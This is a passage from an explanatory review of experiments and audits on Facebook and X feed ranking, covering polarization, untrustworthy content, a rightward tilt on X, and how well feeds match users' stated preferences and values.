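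A rough calculation suggests that without the emergency changes, the ranked feed would still have had about a third less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is 59.1. If the changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the share without them would have been 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78. But the changes covered only the last 51 of the 91 days, which lowers the estimate to about 68.

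The emergency changes would have had to cut untrustworthy content by about 73% after November 3 to remove the gap entirely. A cut that large is possible because the two teams measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news outlets with poor or mixed ratings, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from sources with two or more reports for misinformation. The changes may have reduced the second group much more. Still, the 24% figure alone does not overturn the finding that the ranked feed showed less untrustworthy content, but it makes the size of the difference unreliable.

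Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that comparing Facebook's status quo with another ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that the status quo itself changed during the experiment, which is a separate problem. They seem right, because readers could not learn from a caveat about other treatments that the control group had an unusual feed for more than half of the study.

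The argument later widened to the whole collaboration. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of Guess's co-authors, strongly rejected the charge that researchers had given Meta control over how to code the variables, but agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original papers had explicitly mentioned the emergency changes.

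Both sides can be right, because the academics may have had full control over the analysis and still have lacked, or left out, an important fact about the feed. Bagchi and colleagues point out that registering a study in advance does not solve this, because platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed for the duration of the study. There is no evidence that Meta did this in 2020, when the need to act against false claims about the election gave it another obvious reason to change its feed.

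### Which results the changes affect

The finding on untrustworthy content is the most vulnerable to this criticism. The figures for political and partisan content could also be wrong, since sources of misinformation often post partisan news as well. The one-fifth drop in time spent on Facebook is much less vulnerable, because political posts and news each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, and demoting some of them is unlikely to explain a drop that large. The criticism concerns Facebook's feed and does not directly apply to the Instagram results.

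The null result on polarization is harder to judge. Two of the three surveys during the experiment took place after November 3, when the control group had the modified feed. If Facebook's ordinary ranking makes people more hostile and the emergency changes temporarily reduced that effect, the difference between the two groups would have been smaller than normal, and the experiment would have understated the harm.

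There is some evidence against this for misinformation. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment from the same project, which cut what people saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70% on both platforms. The cut had no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had seen a lot of this content beforehand. If a 70% cut does not change attitudes within a few months, a 24% cut probably doesn't either.

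This is of limited help because that experiment also ran during the 2020 election, when Facebook was already limiting such content for everyone. The 63 changes may also have affected more than misinformation. The null result is best read as comparing a chronological feed with the feed Facebook ran during an emergency, so it is weaker evidence about the ranked feed that users have had in ordinary months.

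### Does ranking separate left from right?

Another dispute concerns a companion paper by Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues in the same issue of Science. Their study was observational and used aggregated data on 208 million US adults and about 640,000 links to political news, from September 2020 to February 2021. As Iyer explains, they compared the people who could have seen each link in their feeds, the people who did see it, and the people who clicked or reacted. If the links that liberals and conservatives saw overlap less than the links they could have seen, ranking may have separated the two groups.

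The researchers measured segregation with an index. They took the percentage of each link's audience that was conservative, averaged it over everything conservatives saw, and subtracted the average over everything liberals saw. The index is 0 if both sides see the same things and 1 if they have nothing in common. When the researchers grouped links by website, the index was around 0.35 for what people actually saw, higher than for what they could have seen. They concluded that ranking increased segregation.

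Messing objected in a letter to Science that grouping links by website can mislead. For example, a video site might have two political videos, one with 90 conservative viewers and 10 liberal ones, and the other with the reverse. Counted by website, conservatives and liberals all visit a site whose audience is half conservative, so the index is 0. Counted by video, the average conservative sees a video whose audience is 82% conservative and the average liberal sees one whose audience is 18% conservative, so the index is 0.64.

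Measuring segregation by website makes sites such as YouTube, Reddit and Twitter look far more mixed than they are. If Facebook's ranking pushed links to these sites down and links to partisan news sites up, segregation by website would rise even if people saw nothing more partisan than before. When González-Bailón and colleagues measured segregation by individual link, it was much higher overall but did not differ meaningfully before and after ranking.

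González-Bailón and Lazer wrote in their response, printed with the letter, that this average combines opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation for links that friends and pages shared, and greatly reduced it for links in groups. It also increased segregation among the people most interested in politics for most of the period. On another measure, of how far audiences are from an even mix, ranking made audiences more one-sided even for individual links, especially on the right.

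Messing has the better case on the overall index, and counting by website understates segregation, a limitation stated in the original paper. But the response gives good reason to look beyond the average. A feed that separates people in one place and mixes them in another still has effects, and the most politically active users may matter out of proportion to their number.

The two sides also read the chronological-feed experiment differently. Messing notes that the ranked feed showed people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did, which is the opposite of a filter bubble. González-Bailón and Lazer reply that the ranked feed increased exposure to like-minded posts by more than it decreased exposure to opposing ones. The published shares do not quite support that description, since the ranked feed increased exposure to like-minded posts by 5.6 percentage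 points and to opposing posts by 2.0. These shares cover posts of every kind, so they do not contradict Messing's claim, which was only about political posts.

Both sides agree that ranking is only one of Facebook's algorithms. The company also recommends friends, pages and groups, and these recommendations help determine which posts a user could see. A comparison that starts from the posts available to each user leaves out any segregation that happened earlier. Since 2020, Facebook has also added algorithmically selected posts from outside a user's connections, so it now ranks a wider pool of posts than the one in this dispute.

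## X in 2023: switching the algorithm on and switching it off

The Meta experiment took ranking away from people who were used to it. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues did the same on X, and also gave a ranked feed to people who had not been using one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching the ranked feed on moved opinions about several current issues to the right, but switching it off did not move them back.

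The researchers think the ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts, whose posts keep appearing in the chronological feed after ranking stops. If they are right, an experiment that only switches ranking off will miss much of ranking's effect, and the null result on Facebook and Instagram is less surprising. The evidence that switching the algorithm on has an effect is fairly good, but the researchers' explanation is less certain because it relies on comparing people who had chosen different feeds before the study began.

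### Two experiments in one sample

In 2023, X users could choose between the default "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. Anyone could switch, so the researchers did not need X's cooperation. They recruited users through the polling company YouGov and paid them $2.50 to stay on one feed and complete a second survey about seven weeks later. The 4,965 people who finished had all said they used X at least several times a month. Their average age was about 50, and 46% were Democrats, 32% independents and 21% Republicans.

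At the start, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. Each participant then had an equal chance of being assigned to either feed, regardless of which they had used before, so about half of each group had to switch.

This design contains two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, comparing those who switched with those who stayed gives the effect of turning ranking on. Among the 3,759 who began on the ranked feed, the same comparison gives the effect of turning it off. Switching was randomized, but people had chosen their starting feeds, so comparisons between the two experiments are not randomized.

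### Opinions after seven weeks

The raw results for the four groups were:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological (626) | Switched on (580) | Stayed ranked (1,918) | Switched off (1,841) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
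| Negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

The second row shows an average score for how much people prioritized issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm on raised it by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It also raised the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2), and the share with a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0).

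These intervals are wide, and two of them nearly reach zero. About 146 of the 580 people who switched to the algorithmic feed called the investigations unacceptable. About 114 would have done so at the same rate as people who stayed on the chronological feed, so the result depends on the answers of about 32 people.

To guard against a chance result on any one question, the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, described effects of this size as small by the usual standards (Dolan, 2026, *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*).

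Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by 0.02 s.d., also in the conservative direction, but the difference was far from statistically significant. The published p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. This experiment had three times as many people, so its estimate is more precise than the one for switching the algorithm on.

Engagement changed more as one would expect. A combined measure rose by 0.14 standard deviations when people switched the algorithm on and fell by 0.06 when they switched it off, although the fall was not quite statistically significant.

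### Party loyalty, polarization and wellbeing

Neither switching the algorithm on (−0.004 s.d.) nor switching it off (0.002 s.d.) changed a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization. The interval for switching on runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.03, which rules out an effect as large as the one on opinions. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that views on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

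That is plausible, but this null result covers a different set of people. The combined measure includes only 3,337 participants, 2,278 of them Democrats. It leaves out about 1,600 others, presumably independents, who have no party of their own to feel warmer toward.

When Gauthier and colleagues split the sample by party, they found that opinions changed among Republicans and independents but hardly changed among Democrats. They warn that the sample is too small to test such differences reliably. Still, the polarization measure mostly covers people whose opinions stayed the same and seems to leave out many whose opinions changed.

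The result for wellbeing is less precise. Switching the algorithm on raised a measure of dissatisfaction with life by 0.03 standard deviations, with an interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.10. Seven weeks of the ranked feed probably did not make people much less satisfied with their lives, but the study could have missed an effect nearly as large as the political one.

### What the ranked feed contained

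Some participants (784 at the start and 599 at the end) also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. Because the extension recorded both feeds for the same person, differences between people who prefer one feed and people who prefer the other don't distort the comparison. The language model Llama 3 labelled the posts by political leaning and type of account, and human annotators checked a selection.

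| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Median likes per post | 40 | 933 |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The median post had 40 likes in the chronological feed and 933 in the ranked feed. The median is a better measure of the change in popularity than the average, which a few viral posts can dominate.

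After adjusting for differences between users, the researchers found that the ranked feed increased the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points, or about 20%, and the share of liberal posts by 1.0 point, or about 3%. This put the ranked feed further to the right than the chronological feed, although liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative ones in both.

When users switched the algorithm on, the share of posts in their feeds from news organizations fell by 15.5 percentage points, or 58%. Liberal and conservative outlets each lost more than half their share. The fall in news was more than five times as large as the rise in conservative posts, and either change might have moved users' opinions.

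Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, another of the researchers, said in an interview for T-invariant's *Social Networks* that separating the two would take a different experiment, with a feed that researchers controlled. In the extension data, switching the algorithm off brought back a lot of news, raising posts from liberal outlets by 0.50 s.d. and from conservative outlets by 0.28 s.d. Opinions did not change, which is weak evidence against the loss of news as the main cause, although an opinion formed while reading less news could easily persist after the news returned.

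The amount of conservative content doesn't explain who changed their mind either. Conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of political posts among Democrats, but only from 52.4% to 54.2% among Republicans and independents, the group whose opinions shifted. Zhuravskaya's explanation is that it is very hard to convince people of something they are sure is false, so a message mostly persuades those in doubt.

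### How a follow outlasts the feed

The proposed mechanism is that the ranked feed includes posts from activists whom users do not follow, and some users start following them. When those users go back to the chronological feed, they still follow these activists, so the feed shows everything the activists post.

Even a few new follows can change the chronological feed a lot if those accounts post often. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts that each post once a day. If the ranked feed leads this person to follow two activists who each post 15 times a day, 30 of the 130 daily posts in the chronological feed will come from those two.

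After the experiment, the researchers collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants, 556 of whom had begun on the chronological feed. Among these 556, switching the algorithm on increased the following of conservative accounts by 0.17 s.d. and of conservative activists by 0.18 s.d. (0.05 to 0.32). It did not significantly change the following of liberal accounts or news outlets.

In the raw data, the value for conservative accounts was 11.7% for people who switched the algorithm on and 8.0% for those who kept it off. The paper's text describes this as the chance of following any conservative account, but a later figure labels it a share. The second reading fits better, because no whole number of people in either group gives exactly 11.7%. Conservative accounts probably made up 11.7% of the average follow list among those who switched it on, a modest change spread over many people's lists.

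The extension recorded the chronological feed even for people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked one, which makes it possible to check whether their new follows had changed it. Conservative accounts' share of posts was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed than in the feeds of those who had stayed on the chronological one, an increase of about 60%. No such gap existed before the experiment. The interval is wide because the sample was small. If the 599 people who ran the extension at the end had the same mix of starting feeds as everyone else, only about 145 of them had begun on the chronological feed.

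Each of these steps has some support, but the last one, from the follow list to opinions, is an inference, because nobody was assigned to follow or unfollow activists. Opinions can also last regardless of whom people follow, since someone who decides in July that a prosecution is unfair may still think so in September.

The researchers cite studies in which people quit a platform altogether. Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization, and leaving it in 2020 seemed to reduce support for Trump, though that result missed the threshold its researchers had set in advance. Quitting removes both the ranking and the followed accounts, so it should have a larger effect than switching feeds if the mechanism is right. But quitting also removes everything else on the platform, so other explanations fit these results just as well.

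This mechanism also fits Facebook less well. In 2020, Facebook's feed drew mainly on friends and pages that people already followed, so it had fewer chances to introduce strangers. The mechanism may explain the Meta null result, but Gauthier and colleagues have evidence for it only on X.

### When the following happens

The mechanism works only if people follow most of the additional conservative accounts early in their time on the ranked feed. Among people who began on that feed, conservative accounts made up 9.8% of the follow lists of those who stayed and 10.0% for those who switched off, even though those who stayed had seven more weeks of recommendations. If the feed had kept leading people to follow conservative accounts at a steady rate, those who stayed should have ended up following more of them.

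Opinions fit the same pattern. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed held views close to those of people who had used it all along. On Zelensky, the figures were 40.9% and 41.0%. This is roughly what we would expect if the feed moves new users' views to a certain point within weeks and then has little further effect.

In *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, Costa asks what could happen over a few years if seven weeks in the study can shift opinions. Widmer likewise noted that people have used such feeds for years. In the table, long-time users of the ranked feed were no further to the right than the newcomers, which suggests that the effect may not keep growing. But the two groups had chosen different feeds and may have started with different opinions, so the match could be a coincidence.

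### Is the difference between on and off real?

A significant effect in one experiment and a non-significant one in another do not prove that the effects differ. The second could be a weaker or noisier version of the first. The right test is whether switching the algorithm off has an equal and opposite effect to switching it on. Gauthier and colleagues ran this test but reported the result only in their supplement. The estimates in the main article are enough to run a rough version of it.

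If the effects were equal and opposite, they would add up to zero. For the overall index they add up to 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141 s.d. The published p-values imply standard errors of about 0.043 and 0.023. Because the two experiments involved different people, the standard error of the sum is

√(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.049

The sum is 2.9 standard errors from zero. If the effects were symmetrical, a sum at least that far from zero would occur by chance less than once in 200 times. The same calculation gives a clear difference for policy priorities and for Ukraine, and a borderline one for the Trump investigations. For engagement, the sum is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so there is little sign of asymmetry.

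The difference in political opinions is therefore unlikely to be noise. But Widmer said the researchers had not expected the effects to be so clearly one-directional, and the University of St.Gallen calls the asymmetry "very surprising at first". An unexpected pattern deserves more caution than a predicted one, because researchers who look at enough patterns will find some striking ones by chance.

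The team's preregistered plan is less detailed than the final analysis. *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes* (Hodler 2023), the registry entry, describes one comparison between about 3,000 US users on the ranked feed and 3,000 on the chronological feed for six weeks. The entry's public fields don't include a plan to split participants by starting feed, though its private fields may.

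Without the split, the average effect over everyone would be about 0.017 s.d., with a standard error of about 0.02. This average puts 24% of the weight on an effect of 0.124 and 76% on one of −0.017, whose sign is reversed here because the comparison runs from chronological to ranked. A team that had made only this single comparison would have reported no detectable effect on political opinions.

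The split is still legitimate. Half the participants were assigned to the feed they already had, so starting feed is an obvious variable to account for, as the paper's main model does for every outcome. The effect on the overall index is also too strong to be explained by having two chances to find one. But because the public plan didn't name the split, readers have less protection against a lucky result, and a second experiment of the same kind would be more useful than usual.

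### People who had chosen the chronological feed

The switch-on estimate comes from 1,206 people who had left X's default feed, which most users never do. They were slightly older than the other participants, more often white (82% versus 77%) and more often college-educated (63% versus 56%). They also used X more often and were more likely to use it for hard news.

These differences do not bias the switch-on estimate, because the 1,206 participants were randomly assigned to two groups, but they do limit the people to whom it applies. The asymmetry may also arise because people who choose a chronological feed react more strongly to a change of feed than people who keep the default.

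Gauthier and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they gave more weight to participants who resembled the other group, so that the two groups matched on characteristics such as age and education, and the results held. Second, they used all their data on participants to predict who would start on the chronological feed. Among people who started on the same feed, those who resembled chronological users did not respond differently from the rest.

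Both checks can use only traits that the survey measured. The researchers concede that a trait such as a desire for control might lead someone to choose the chronological feed and also to react differently to new content. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, makes the same point in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) and adds strong political views as another such trait. People who dislike having their feed chosen for them might well be more resistant to the algorithm, which would make the switch-on effect larger for everyone else. They might also find a sudden stream of posts by activists more striking than people who see such posts every day.

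Many of the 1,206 users had probably used the ranked feed before, because it was the default and using the chronological feed took an active choice. That is also a problem for the paper's description of this as an effect of first exposure. If the ranked feed's influence lasts, these users should already have followed some of the accounts it promotes, and switching it on again should have had less effect. Perhaps they had left it early, or perhaps it recommended different accounts in 2023 than before. Either would fit the result, but both are more complicated than a single exposure with a permanent effect.

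No group in the experiment switched to the ranked feed and then back to the chronological one. The people who switched on stayed on until the final survey, and those who switched off had started with ranking long before. Some summaries of the study miss this, including Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), which says the effects "are shown to persist even after users return to a chronological feed". Zhuravskaya says that the experiment cannot show how long the effect lasts. A direct test would move chronological users to the ranked feed for seven weeks, return a random half of them to the chronological feed, and survey everyone again some weeks later.

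### Compliance and dropout

The researchers could not observe most participants' feeds, so they asked people whether they had kept to the assigned one. About 85% said they had, always or most of the time. Some may have exaggerated because their payment depended on it, but among those who installed the extension, 89% were on the right feed. The results also held when the researchers looked only at people whose feed had been confirmed through the extension.

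Noncompliance makes the two groups more alike, so it would normally hide an effect rather than create one. It might still have contributed to the asymmetry if people told to give up the ranked feed kept returning to it. But for an effect of −0.12 s.d. to shrink enough to fall inside an interval whose lower end is about −0.03, noncompliance would have had to remove more than three-quarters of the difference in feed use between the groups. If 15% of each group used the wrong feed, the difference would shrink by only about 30%.

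Dropout is a slightly more serious concern. About 22% of participants did not complete the final survey, and the rate was higher for people who had to change feeds (22.7%) than for those who did not (20.9%). If liberals who disliked the ranked feed were especially likely to quit, the remaining group would look more conservative even if nobody had changed their mind.

Gauthier and colleagues used Lee bounds to test whether dropout drives their results, and concluded that it does not. This method removes people from the group with less dropout until both groups have lost the same share. One calculation removes those with the highest scores and another removes those with the lowest, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the effect.

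A rough calculation supports them on the main index. Equalizing these dropout rates means removing about 2.3% of the people who did not have to change. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the most liberal 2.3% raises that group's average by about 0.055 standard deviations. In this worst case, which is unlikely, the estimated effect would fall from 0.124 to about 0.07, still positive but no longer clearly distinguishable from zero.

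### Engagement or the owner's politics

The experiment took place more than six months after Elon Musk bought Twitter and about a year before he endorsed Trump in July 2024. The feed may have changed after that. Graham and his colleague Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after the endorsement, and that right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than progressive ones.

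Two audits from the 2024 election found a similar tilt. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared the ranked and chronological feeds of 1,120 synthetic accounts on X. The ranked feed amplified right-leaning content by 23%, close to the 20% that Gauthier and colleagues had measured a year earlier, and made no significant difference to left-leaning content. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) found that X also amplified political commentators and influencers, most of all for politically neutral accounts. This is relevant to the follow-list mechanism because a newcomer's early follows may depend heavily on what the feed shows first. Synthetic accounts have no opinions to change, so these audits can confirm only Gauthier and colleagues' findings about content.

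None of these studies can establish why the feed leans right. Zhuravskaya said that her team could not distinguish deliberate favouritism from a politically neutral system that promotes whatever holds people's attention. She sees indirect signs that conservative posts are more engaging. For instance, the ranked feed promoted liberal and conservative activists by about the same number of percentage points, but it did not lead users to follow more of the liberal ones. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the change in opinions may be a by-product of competition for attention, and that the same kind of ranking could favour other politics in another country.

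Ranking for engagement probably explains part of the tilt, since the study of Twitter in 2020 found that ranking already gave the larger right-wing party an advantage in most countries studied, before Musk owned the company. If engagement explains all of it, the tilt comes from the default objective, and a change of owner would not remove it. If X added a preference for conservative posts, it could drop that preference and still rank for engagement.

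## Twitter and X feeds compared with what users say they want

Whatever causes the tilt in X's ranked feed, people might still be getting the posts they want. One way researchers check this is to collect a user's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment, then have the user or a classifier judge the posts in each.

Unlike the seven-week experiment on X, an audit of this kind measures what the feeds select, not their lasting effects on people. But because it compares feeds for the same user, a few hundred people are enough to detect fairly small differences between them.

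### Asking 806 users about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues ran their audit in February 2023 without Twitter's help. Participants lived in the United States, used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied each person's ranked feed while hiding it, and the researchers requested the chronological feed at the same time. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets from each feed appeared in both. People could take part up to four times, so the 806 users provided 1,730 sets of answers.

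For each tweet, participants rated the author's emotions and their own. If the tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it attacked the other side, and how it made them feel about the left and the right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Anger differed most between the feeds. In an earlier version of the paper, Milli and colleagues report that 62% of political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and that 46% attacked the other side, compared with 38%. After reading the ranked tweets, readers also felt 0.17 s.d. worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side.

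These effects look smaller in raw units. The researchers measured them in standard deviations of each user's average rating for chronological tweets, and these averages vary less than ratings of single tweets. Readers rated how their feelings changed on a scale from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and non-political tweets counted as 0. The average change in feeling toward political opponents was −0.11 in the chronological feed and −0.15 in the ranked one.

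Ranked tweets made readers feel more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because platforms test their ranking systems partly on whether people come back. The language model GPT-4 labelled the same tweets, and its labels mostly matched readers' judgments of what the feeds contained. However, it rated authors in the ranked feed as less happy, while readers saw no difference in the authors' happiness.

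Tweets from the reader's opponents made up 16% of political tweets in the ranked feed and 11% in the chronological one, while the share from the reader's own side barely changed (50% and 48%). Some of the extra anger may therefore have come from the larger share of opponents' tweets. As in most of these comparisons, the result also combines the effects of ranking and of a wider pool of tweets.

Users slightly preferred the tweets in the ranked feed overall. With "yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, the average answer to whether they wanted such tweets was 0.53 for the ranked feed and 0.51 for the chronological one, a difference of 0.06 s.d. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed, with an average of 0.47 for the ranked feed and 0.52 for the chronological one (−0.18 s.d.). That gap is equivalent to about five in every 100 political tweets moving from "yes"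 to "indifferent". It is modest, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if people replied to angry political tweets because they wanted more of them.

The study's sample and procedure somewhat limit how far its results generalize. Participants were younger than Twitter users in general, and about 77% were Democrats or leaned that way. They also judged every tweet in turn, while ordinary users scroll past many of them.

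### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build another feed from the roughly 18 different tweets each user had judged. They kept the ten with the highest stated preference, breaking ties at random. In a variant described in their supplement, they took half a point off any tweet that attacked the other side. This penalty only broke ties, because a hostile tweet that the user wanted still ranked above a friendly one that left the user indifferent.

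The table shows how each feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| | Ranked feed | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostility breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Attacks on the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Reader's view of opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
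| Reader wants such tweets | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |

The large gain in the last row is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used the same users' answers to pick the tweets and to calculate the average. A platform would have to predict those answers, and some of its predictions would be wrong.

The other rows are easier to judge against a random choice of tweets. About half the candidates came from each feed, so ten drawn at random would have scored roughly midway between the two feeds, about 0.24 s.d. angrier than the chronological feed and about 0.09 s.d. worse for the reader's view of opponents. Compared with that random draw, users' choices removed half of the extra anger but did not improve how they felt about opponents.

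The reason is that people mostly rejected attacks on their own side. Tweets attacking the reader's opponents made up 34% of political tweets in the ranked feed and 33% in the stated-preference feed. The drawback of giving people what they asked for was a more one-sided feed. Of the three main feeds, the stated-preference feed had the largest share of tweets from the reader's own side and the smallest share from the other side.

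Ranking less hostile tweets first when users' ratings tied cut attacks on the reader's opponents to 17% of political tweets, with no loss in stated preference. Users could choose from only three answers, so many tweets tied, and a rule that applied only to ties could change much of the feed. But the preference for less hostile tweets came from the researchers, since users had given the hostile tweets the same rating as the ones that replaced them.

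The one-sidedness may also result from the small pool. Milli and colleagues suggest that users might welcome civil tweets from the other side, but that such tweets could have been rare among the 18 candidates, since the engagement ranking had chosen about half of the pool. They also contrast their result with Amanda Agan and colleagues' research on Facebook, in which ranking by stated preference reduced exposure to people of the user's own race or religion. People may be more willing to admit to a political bias than to a racial one, or they may endorse their political bias.

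A small study points the other way. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 put together a news feed for an invented person. The participants tried to make the feeds accurate and diverse, and their feeds used more reliable sources than one that maximized engagement. But people may be more broad-minded when choosing for someone else. Kim and colleagues also excluded anyone whose stated preferences matched their behaviour, which was only 4 of the 38 people who otherwise qualified.

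### Values and replies on X

Asking people about every post is slow, so another approach is to ask what they care about in general. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this with 715 American X users in September and October 2024. The users completed a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic human values, which include tradition, caring and the protection of nature. A browser extension collected both of their feeds, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed.

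The researchers looked only at posts from accounts that the user followed and measured which of them X promoted into the For You feed. Because this comparison leaves out strangers' posts, it comes closer to isolating the effect of ranking than Milli and colleagues' audit does. X tended to promote posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition, and to demote posts about caring for people, being dependable and protecting nature.

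Epstein and colleagues then compared each user's own ordering of the values with the order in which X promoted them. A rank correlation of 0 means that the two orders are unrelated, and a negative one that they tend to run in opposite directions. They made the same comparison for the posts available from followed accounts, and for the posts that users liked, reposted or replied to over the next 24 hours:

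| Match with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that fit their values fairly well, but X's selection from those accounts leans slightly against those values, with an overall correlation for promotion of −0.15. The resulting feed could still fit the user's values on balance, only less well than the full set of posts from the accounts they follow. The title of Fast Company Middle East's article about the research, *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, overstates this finding.

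The same article reports that the mismatch is more than four times larger for Democrats than for Republicans, but this ratio means little because the Republican figure is so close to zero. In the team's own replication, the figure was slightly positive for Republicans (0.04) and −0.20 for Democrats. The replication therefore again found a gap between the parties, but not a mismatch for Republicans.

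The gap could exist even if X treats Democrats and Republicans the same way. Epstein and colleagues appear to have estimated a single amplification figure for each value across all users. If X promoted posts about tradition equally to everyone, its feed would clash more with the values of people who care less about tradition, and the correlations would differ between the parties.

The researchers' own explanation centres on replies. Likes and reposts fitted users' values, but replies did so much less, and Democrats' replies went slightly against theirs. Only 6.8% of the reactions were replies, but a reply had up to 27 times the weight of a like. If the other 93.2% had all been likes, replies would have contributed about two-thirds of the total score under the 2023 weights:

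6.8 × 13.5 / (6.8 × 13.5 + 93.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.66

The share would be about 42% under the reply weight of 5.0 that X published in August 2026. A user who argues with posts they object to could therefore cause the system to show them more such posts, leading to more arguments and still more of those posts.

The evidence for this loop is thin. The analysis of users' own behaviour covered 961 reactions from 149 people, so if 6.8% of those were replies, the results for replies depend on about 65 replies, divided between the parties. Epstein and colleagues say that their data fit the explanation but that it still needs a causal test. Epstein also told 404 Media that the party gap might arise because X has more right-wing content overall (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

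Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave better support for the basic mechanism. Responding to the study, he said that predicting replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", and that the company knew angry replies led people to see more of it. He also said that in July 2026 X gave predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight, and that this reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. 404 Media reports no data to support the claimed reduction. If the claim is right, X has greatly reduced the problem found in the 2024 results while still ranking for engagement.

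### Accounts that could not reply

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* partly tests the explanation about replies, because its synthetic accounts never wrote any. In November 2024, the language model GPT-4o ran these new accounts as 14 invented people based on census and polling data. Each account had four sessions a day on each feed. For each post, GPT-4o could like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

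The ranked feed still contained more hostile material. Toxic posts, meaning those a classifier labeled abusive or harmful, made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and about 5.4% of the ranked one. Polarizing posts, which set groups against each other in moral terms, rose from 14.0% to about 18.5%, a 32% increase. In Milli and colleagues' data, tweets attacking the other side rose from 8.5% to 11.6% of all tweets, a 36% increase. Although the definitions differ, the increases measured with human readers in 2023 and with a classifier in 2024 were similar in size.

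As in Epstein and colleagues' study, left-leaning accounts fared worse. Their ranked feeds had 80% more toxic content than their chronological feeds, while right-leaning accounts saw no significant increase. Since none of these accounts had ever replied to anything, a user's own angry replies cannot be the whole explanation. X may have predicted replies from the behaviour of similar users, or treated opening the replies as a sign of interest.

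X amplified right-leaning posts by 22% for left-leaning accounts and 25% for right-leaning ones. These similar increases look more like a general tendency of the feed than a response to each user. The share of left-leaning posts, by contrast, hardly changed for left-leaning accounts and fell by 17% for right-leaning ones.

X may treat new accounts run by a language model differently from those of established users. The new accounts also selected whom to follow from X's suggestions, so X had already influenced the chronological feeds used as the baseline. In those feeds, right-leaning posts were more than twice as common as left-leaning ones, the reverse of human participants' chronological feeds in 2023.

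### Should stated preferences count for more?

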